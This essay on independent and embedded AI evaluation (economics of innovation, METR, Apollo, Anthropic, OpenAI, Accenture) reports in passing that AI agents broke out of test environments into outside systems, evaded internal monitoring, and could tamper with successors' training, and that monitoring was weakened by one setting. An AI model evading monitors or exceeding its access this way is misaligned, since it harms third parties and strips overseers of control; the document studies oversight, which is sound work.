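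This assumes that the company keeps its current profit if it does nothing. If a rival is about to launch the better product and cut the company's profit to $20 million, the company gains $110 million by launching it first. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Schmitz and Levine, 2008) acknowledges that Arrow's critics have shown that more competition can lead to less innovation under other assumptions. The paper still supports Arrow's conclusion, but for a different reason. A firm loses sales while it switches to a new technology, and each lost sale costs a monopolist more than it costs a competitive firm.

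Frontier AI developers look more like the threatened company. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at the leading labs at about two months, so these companies often replace their own products. The reluctance to innovate that Arrow describes could be stronger for tests than for products. A new test that exposes a fault in a popular model threatens profit that its developer already earns, and an outside group has no such profit to lose. But Arrow's newcomer innovates because it expects to profit. A non-profit that invents a good test for deception may earn nothing from it, so his argument explains why a company might not develop such a test, but not why anyone else would.

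### Freedom and focus

A model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, fits the case better because it is about who chooses the research question. In the model, university scientists choose their own projects and methods, while scientists in a firm can be overruled by the owner or manager. Scientists will accept lower pay to have this freedom. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Stern of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found that jobs offering some freedom to pursue their own research, or encouraging them to publish, paid substantially less. The drawback of this freedom is that scientists may choose projects that interest them but have no practical use.

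Whether research is better done in a firm or in academia depends on how far it is from a payoff. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that takes ten stages of research and is worth $10 billion only if all ten succeed. At the last stage, wages matter little compared with the prize, and a firm can make sure everyone works on the task. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will all succeed, so success is worth about $10 million. With that smaller payoff, it matters more that a firm's scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000.

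The simplest version of the model has one scientist. Let *V* be the value of success and *p* the chance that a scientist on the useful line of work succeeds. Let α be the chance that a scientist would choose that line freely, *R* the academic wage, and *z* the extra pay a scientist wants for doing the less appealing work. The firm has to offer *R* + (1 − α)*z*, because nobody knows in advance which work the scientist will prefer.

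- Expected value in the firm: *pV* − *R* − (1 − α)*z*
- Expected value in the university: α*pV* − *R*
- The firm's advantage: (1 − α)(*pV* − *z*)

So the firm does better when *pV* is greater than *z*. For the drug's first stage, assume that free scientists would choose the useful line four times in five. The two wages then imply that *z* is $500,000.

| Chance of success, if the scientist works on it | Expected value in the firm | Expected value in the university |
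|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | −$50,000 | $20,000 |
| 3% | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| 10% | $800,000 | $700,000 |

Only a university would take on the project least likely to succeed. A firm may also drop promising basic research altogether. If an idea could lead either to a product two stages away or to something bigger five stages away, the firm may assign all its scientists to the first, while academics free to choose their own projects would probably make some progress on both.

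Inventing a way to detect whether an AI model is hiding its intentions is like the first stage of developing a drug, since most attempts will fail. Running an established hacking test on a model due for release in two weeks is more like the last stage, when it is unhelpful for a tester to pursue other ideas. The comparison therefore supports freedom more for people who invent methods than for people who apply them.

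It also supports giving researchers freedom, rather than separation as such. A non-profit that must deliver exactly what its grant specifies has little more freedom than an employee does. A company can leave its researchers alone, and Aghion and colleagues consider such hybrids, but its managers can change their minds when a launch is close. A university is better placed to protect that freedom, which seems the best reason to think that legal separation matters for creativity.

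### Do small teams have newer ideas?

The best-known evidence for small groups is *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Nature, 2019). Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, and found that smaller teams tended to disrupt their fields with new ideas while larger teams tended to develop existing ones.

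Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later authors cite. If they cite a paper and ignore the older work it drew on, the paper has eclipsed that work. *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* gives the formula:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If those numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. It runs from −1 for work that only develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that completely displaces them.

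Important work can still get a low score. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a paper on making a Bose-Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter that theorists had already described. Later papers nearly always cited it together with its predecessors, so it counts as developing work, though it helped win a Nobel Prize.

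In that version, single authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited papers, but 72 per cent more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Small teams may choose different subjects, so the researchers also compared each scientist's work in small and larger teams, and controlled for the papers' content. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

The pattern held in 90 per cent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, which makes the pattern harder to apply to AI. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals.

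Researchers also dispute whether the pattern is real. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that the index penalises long reference lists, which larger teams tend to write. For example, if a later paper has a 1 per cent chance of citing any given reference, independently of the others, its chance of citing at least one is 18 per cent for a list of 20 references and 45 per cent for a list of 60. The longer list makes the paper look less disruptive even if its ideas are just as new. In an analysis of about 60 million publications, evening out the length of the reference lists reversed the result. An alternative measure that takes one reference at a time also reversed it, and was better at identifying Nobel-winning work.

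In the same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the alternative measure misclassifies developmental work as disruptive, and that larger teams still produce more strongly developmental work after controlling for the length of the list. Wu is one of the original researchers. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had earlier defended the finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, arguing that small teams' contributions can take a decade or more to show, so a five-year window can wrongly make large teams look more disruptive. The *SciSciNet* database shows the original pattern across 48.6 million publications, but it uses the original index, so it cannot settle the dispute about that index. For now, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the original finding.

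Even if the finding holds, it is about team size rather than independence, since a three-person team can work inside Google and an independent government institute could have hundreds of staff. The 2017 version has one result more relevant to independence. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from several leading government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write safe ones to please them, or that a small team may feel bound to the plan it promised. Any of these explanations would fit Aghion's model, in which what matters is who controls the choice of work. Another possibility is that agencies prefer to fund safe research that would have happened anyway.

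In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" and to expect most of them to fail. For AI testing, keeping the efforts disconnected may be the harder part of that advice to follow.

### Where some tests came from

METR's best-known invention is the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people had needed. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time people need, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR used the measure in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 later that year and still reports it, now using harder tasks.

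This method required somebody to pay skilled people for many hours of work that would not go into any product, but it did not require a company's secrets. People who argue that independence makes research more creative expect outsiders to fund this kind of work. But METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, so the idea did not come from people with no experience in the industry.

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released the benchmark SWE-bench in 2023. They collected 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, asked models to fix them, and checked each fix with the project's own tests. The best model at the time solved about 2 per cent. In 2024 OpenAI had professional programmers check many of the problems. They found that a large share were vague or had tests that could reject correct answers, so OpenAI released a cleaned-up set of 500 called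 SWE-bench Verified. Developers regularly quoted scores on it when launching models. OpenAI stopped using it in early 2026 because of faulty tests and leaked answers.

SWE-bench itself owed something to a large company's work. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021 with its Codex model, had helped make it standard to judge a model's code by running it. OpenAI's staff wrote the 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub and might have seen the answers to existing problems. Insiders know best what a model was trained on. OpenAI had in turn adapted HumanEval's scoring from earlier academic work.

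These three examples suggest that outsiders and companies often build on each other's work to develop a good test, with outsiders contributing a new question and a company contributing money or knowledge of its models. Three examples are too few to show which group invents more.

A recent testing method required an outside tester and a company to cooperate. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted to test a Google model without showing Google the questions or obtaining the model. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run the test, and hardware checks confirmed that nothing else was running. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a sealed computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This addresses the problem that FrontierMath had.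 The public learned that the method works but not how the model performed, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score.

### What only large companies have

The argument that independence makes testing more inventive is weakest when tests depend on a company's resources, because an idea for a test is of little use to someone who cannot run it. AVERI could not have tried its method without Google's model and hardware. Apollo Research's proposed training-run assessments would need developers to hand over their checkpoints, and few outsiders could have run OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment. Evaluators also need time to develop new tests, so a company that invites them for only a week will mostly get old ones.

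These limits on access probably make outsiders less inventive and also influence which tests they invent. People who can only send queries to a model will invent tests that rely on queries. Deeper access would let them try other things, and many of the barriers to it come from companies' decisions rather than from the small size of outside groups.

Independence from developers might not keep testers inventive if testing became a big business. Kalkar and colleagues worry that a lucrative evaluation industry could reduce its work to "streamlined checklists". A firm that sells hundreds of similar audits has good reason to reuse last year's method, whoever pays. Kalkar and colleagues also want evidence of what a method can measure before anyone relies on it, wherever it came from. This qualifies the argument that independence encourages creativity, since a new test can easily be a bad one.

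### When outsiders think alike

Suppose five evaluators each have a 30 per cent chance of missing the same fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it about once in 400 tries (0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024). If they all miss it because of a shared assumption, they will miss it together 30 per cent of the time, and the last four add nothing. Evans's "disconnected" efforts are valuable because they are less likely to share the same mistakes.

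In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva doubt that AI evaluators are disconnected in this way. Kalkar and colleagues report that the three see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier company staff, who often have "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. The danger is an ideological "monoculture" in which people scrutinise their own methods too gently.

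In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced such connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which campaigns for independent evaluation. He found people moving between AI companies, effective altruist charities and evaluators, many of which share philanthropic funders. The head of one member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before running the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity in the same network. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded charities that set up the oil industry's inspectors. He argues that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, because the public has to trust it, even if the people involved have sold their shares or changed their views.

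That is a fair point about trust, but it is less relevant to whether the tests are any good. A map of jobs and grants shows how people could come to think alike, but it doesn't identify any fault they missed as a result. Bak-Coleman also has his own view of the risks, and calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims".

The political critics disagree about what the shared outlook is. Bak-Coleman thinks effective altruists take far-fetched dangers too seriously. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The usual reply is that the field is small and needs people with lab experience, which explains why its members think alike but does not make their views more varied.

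An unusual outlook can lead to new tests. People who worry about AI systems escaping human control have a reason to ask, as METR did, whether a group of agents could run unnoticed inside a company. A marketing department has no obvious reason to ask that. But it becomes a problem when nearly all the outsiders share the same worry. Kalkar and colleagues think that evaluators may hold strong views as long as those views do not determine the findings in advance.

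Evaluators with different backgrounds would help more than evaluators with no views. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, Curi reported. Rivals would certainly be motivated to find faults, but they compete so fiercely that some people doubt these reviews will happen. Kalkar and colleagues would rather bring in people who know the places where AI is used. One of them, Gabriella Waters, has proposed testing AI for accessibility with teams that include disabled people and disability rights advocates, and running trials in homes and workplaces as well as laboratories. The group has a stake in this, because two of its members organise a real-world testing project. Still, such a team would probably find problems that a team made up only of experts on AI catastrophe would not think to look for.

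## Can testers get inside access and remain independent?

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the monitoring software misclassify the agents' traffic and made it much less likely to check what they were doing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider sending queries to a finished model would not have found it.

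But the employee was there because Anthropic had invited METR, and Anthropic could decide not to invite it again. A tester who keeps away from a company can criticize it freely, but may know too little to be useful. Embedded evaluation gives outsiders nearly an employee's access, in an attempt to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's knowledge.

### What a test of the final checkpoint misses

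Apollo Research argued for embedding testers in AI companies in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during an internal test, much earlier in development than outside evaluators usually see a model. According to Apollo, testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

Apollo is clearly right about the timing, and OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. Charnock and colleagues list three incidents at Anthropic in which models undergoing cybersecurity tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into other organisations' systems. One of Meta's models reportedly did the same to another company. Apollo also worries that a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. The damage would then be done before anyone tested the successor's final checkpoint, and those tests might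 miss the tampering.

A developer could solve the timing problem by sending outsiders its internal models earlier, without letting them into the building. However, they would learn little about the company's own procedures. The developer could also try to build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, but Charnock and colleagues point out that these systems change constantly and that outsiders would struggle to verify the copy's accuracy.

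None of this proves that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The best evidence for that claim is that METR found previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had evaded internal monitoring in July. Those exercises were small, and the one at Anthropic covered only part of its monitoring. Apollo also has a stake in the argument, since it said in the same article that it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator.

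OpenAI would have benefited from an earlier warning too. It said the incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Working on someone else's equipment

An embedded evaluator works with the company's computers, models and data. Adan and colleagues did not study embedded evaluators, but their cases show what can happen when somebody else controls the resources for a test. They sorted the twelve African projects by who controlled the design and who controlled resources such as computing, data, money and access to models.

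| Who controlled the test | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Others controlled the resources and at least part of the design | 4 | None in one and minimal in another; not assessed in two where no African author worked on design or analysis |
| African researchers controlled the design but not the resources | 5 | Partial in three; two ran no models and were independent only as critics or reviewers |
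| African researchers controlled the design and at least some of the resources | 3 | Partial in one and high in two |

Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but had no role in the design or analysis. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, so the cost of hardware doesn't explain why the African institutions did so little of the testing. Adan and colleagues think the institutions lacked the expertise, capacity and authority to do more.

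Other projects largely chose their own questions but controlled little else. AfroBench tested models in 64 African languages on temporary credits from two providers, and IrokoBench needed credits from five providers. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities documents access to a model before its release, so their evidence arrived after the developer had decided to release it.

Government institutes, mostly from rich countries, held three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 that followed a similar pattern. In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Singapore ran every test in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that other countries' annotators followed. Other members could sometimes run models too. Australia ran independent tests in both of the 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office ran tests or variations in the second.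 Four institutes that did not lead that second exercise contributed substantially to its design, and all but Kenya's also ran models.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and have clear rights to publish. By their definition, an evaluator controls its resources only if nobody can withdraw them at will during the funded period. An embedded evaluator may therefore have far better equipment than any of the African teams but no more control over it. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator finds, would solve this problem.

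### How embedded evaluation works

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. In an accord with the White House, companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

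An assessment begins with a contract that sets what the evaluators may examine. Charnock and colleagues want every assessment to cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what they can do, and whether its models have developed bad behaviors such as deception. They would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. A company that refused a request for more access would have to explain why.

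The evaluators then go to the company's offices, where they may have to use its laptops in a secure room. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for instance, get a lockable office at the bank they inspect and read-only access to its systems. An AI company could also log what evaluators do and screen their notes before the notes leave the building.

Companies have good reasons for these precautions. Remote testing usually involves sending passwords or access keys over the internet, and an attacker who gets into the evaluator's network might steal them. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company that supplies the laptop can see which files an evaluator opens, and a dishonest manager could use this to work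 out what the evaluator suspects. Bank inspectors have legal powers they can use if a bank is uncooperative, while a visiting evaluator at an AI company has only the contract to rely on.

Evaluators may also interview the people who run safety systems, join meetings and read internal messages. Charnock and colleagues warn companies that employees may be more open in casual conversation than through official channels, and may mention concerns they have never raised with management. They list this as a risk to the company's secrets, but it is also one of the best reasons to give evaluators inside access.

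In return, evaluators agree to secrecy. They may have to pass background checks, sign non-disclosure agreements and wait before taking a job with a competitor. The waiting period protects the company's secrets but not the evaluator's judgement. To protect judgement in banking, American law makes certain senior examiners wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule could apply to AI evaluators, although it would make hiring harder because people in the field often move between evaluators and developers.

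Secrecy agreements cannot keep everything out of court. An American judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written for it about a data breach. An AI company may worry that a court will order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes too. As long as embedding is voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing to admit evaluators.

At the end of an evaluation, the evaluators give the company a draft so it can correct errors and request redactions. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

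Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. These seem hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. If a company can leave after learning what the evaluators found, the public will mainly see the assessments that went well.

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows how some of these terms worked in practice, although it was not a fully embedded assessment. According to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed the four companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and wrote each a private report. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, no company had held back any other information important to its conclusions.

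METR admitted, however, that its need for good working relations had affected how hard it argued against redactions. It had also let companies leave quietly, so readers could not tell whether another company had joined and dropped out.

### Early results at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They noticed limitations in the material that OpenAI first gave them and asked for a more complete set of transcripts, which is easier to do in person. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material for a few people to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

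On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it.

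The agreement limits Apollo's access to a defined scope. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the programme fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise.

Apollo did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, including when the scope is too narrow for it to answer a question. Without that right, readers of a press release might not be able to tell whether six evaluators found nothing or could not look. Apollo had warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

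### The open letter's five conditions

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. They should have full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
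2. Companies should bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and viewpoints. Evaluators should be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. Companies may redact information only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
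4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Companies may make exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

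Several signatories run organisations that could be hired to do this work, including AVERI and Transluce, and one works at METR. They know what evaluators need, but they would also gain if their organisations were hired. The letter is not binding, though the signatories want conditions like these to be standardised and enforced.

The condition on redactions is the most open to abuse. Almost everything about how a frontier company trains its models is intellectual property of some kind. The word "critical" is supposed to narrow the exception, but the letter does not say who decides what is critical. If the company decides, it could meet the condition and still remove most of the evidence.

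### METR at Anthropic

METR's largest embedded assessment so far examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company that improves its models faster has less time to find and fix their faults. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

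In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It would therefore show that information to evaluators, who would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

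The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. These figures alone are consistent with the pace of progress having doubled or having barely changed.

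#### The early warning threshold

The difference between slightly less than double and slightly more mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at double the earlier pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when it is plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than more computing power or other resources.

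In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less confident in a private version, which METR also saw. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that the acceleration on one leading indicator was 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

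METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

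If METR's guess about the cause is right, whether the threshold is met depends on how strictly one reads its second part. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level.

This is the best example so far of what inside access can add. Nobody outside the company could have known that "not yet by a factor of 2" was a close call. METR could compare the two versions and tell the public that the difference mattered, which meant disagreeing with its host.

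#### What Anthropic removed

METR's contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

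METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It used this right and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

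The redactions affected one of the report's most important questions, whether anything will soon slow the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. But he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so readers can see little of METR's argument for this conclusion.

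Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If AI development is going dangerously fast, a document explaining how one company sped up could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR can judge better because it saw the hidden material, though what it disclosed about the redactions does not establish whether each one was necessary.

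### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On the day of the open letter, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will attack models to find weaknesses, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

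The letter's signatories do not want evaluators to have other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and Accenture has a lot of it with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture advertises "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" to its clients and sells a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

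This fails the condition by any ordinary reading of "significant". Accenture also has a worse conflict than a consultant who only wants another contract. It sells services built around Claude, so any of its evaluators who reported that Claude was dangerous would be criticising something their own colleagues sell.

The arrangement may satisfy other parts of the condition. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Anthropic owns or governs Accenture, or that payment depends on the results. But Anthropic funds the work directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better.

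Anthropic's own description of independence, published a month later, is easier to meet. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients and could presumably survive without Anthropic, so it might pass this test while failing the letter's. But a firm can have a strong interest in pleasing a partner even if it could survive without that partner.

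Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models, which may well be true. Accenture would also suffer if it installed a faulty system for a client, so it has some reason to look for ordinary faults, but less reason to publicise them. METR's arrangement fits the condition better because it takes no payment and has no Claude business to protect, although it still relies on free tokens and Anthropic's permission to be there.

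### Verdicts that readers cannot check

Brinsa complained that the public had received METR's verdict without the evidence. Anthropic could reply that this is partly what an outside evaluator is for. Apollo Research argues more generally that a third party can examine a developer's secrets and report only the conclusion, which lends the developer's claims some credibility without revealing anything sensitive. People accept this from financial auditors, whose working papers they never see.

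The credibility of an evaluator's approval depends on how often the evaluator would also approve a dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator approves 95 per cent of safe models. If it also approves 90 per cent of dangerous ones, a reader who began with even odds should end up only 51 per cent confident that an approved model is safe. If it approves 20 per cent of dangerous ones, the reader should end up 83 per cent confident. Good access can reduce the rate of wrongful approvals, but knowing that an evaluator had good access does not tell readers what that rate is.

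Readers have to rely mainly on an evaluator's record to judge whether it has stayed independent. METR's is encouraging, at least with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Despite this public criticism, Anthropic gave METR access again that August, and METR disagreed with it again.

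The headline finding of rapid acceleration is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks, because acceleration may have appealed to investors even though it alarms people who fear losing control of AI. METR published its report while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's disagreement about the threshold is better evidence, because it suggested that Anthropic's public account had been too reassuring. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was probably not just confirming what it already believed.

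A longer stay could make evaluators less critical. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, so that evaluators can follow new models and check whether fixes work. But experiments on conflicts of interest have found that people's private judgements shift in favour of a party they are affiliated with, and evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years are likely to become affiliated with it. Nobody has measured this effect among embedded AI evaluators, who have not been doing the work long enough. Rotating individual evaluators while keeping the same testing organisation might help, though each new person would need time to learn the company's systems.

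Outsiders can check a judgement without all the evidence being published. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that Congress demand to see the full version. Anthropic could also show the hidden evidence to a second evaluator and let it publish its own conclusion. By October the company was working with SecureBio, another evaluation organisation, and was in early talks with several others. If a second evaluator agreed with METR, readers would have more reason to believe METR's conclusion, and the evidence would stay hidden from competitors. This check would be most useful if the second evaluator did not share METR's background and assumptions, and if Anthropic had not chosen it.

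## How do outside findings reach large companies?

An embedded evaluator who finds a fault can explain it in person to the responsible engineer. Most outsiders have to rely on a commissioned report, a flaw report, or a published paper or benchmark. A company can also acquire findings by hiring the researcher who made them or buying a small laboratory. These routes differ in who else learns about the finding and how much of it reaches the company.

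### What the company has to know already

In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A company that does no research in a field will struggle to use other people's research, even if it is free.

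A model from their 1989 paper *Innovation and Learning* puts this in one line:

z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here *z* is the growth in a firm's knowledge, *M* is its own research, *S* is its competitors' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as universities. γ is absorptive capacity, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the firm's own research. Suppose there are 50 units of university research and nothing leaks from competitors. A firm that does 10 units of its own research and can absorb a fifth of the universities' work gains 20 units. If it doubles its own research to 20 units and can then absorb half, it gains 45.

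A developer's safety team finds faults itself and is also the part of the company best able to understand an outsider's report. If an outsider reports that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, somebody has to reproduce the result, rule out a bug in the test, trace the behaviour to something in training and persuade the people who run the training to change it. Cohen and Levinthal stressed that knowledge also has to move between departments, so having one expert who reads all the reports is not enough.

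A company that cut its safety staff because outsiders now did the testing would therefore probably learn less from the outsiders' tests. But a close-knit team of specialists may dismiss ideas it did not come up with. Cohen and Levinthal's evidence came from American manufacturers, so applying it to AI safety teams is an extrapolation, though it fits the cases below fairly well.

### Reports for system cards

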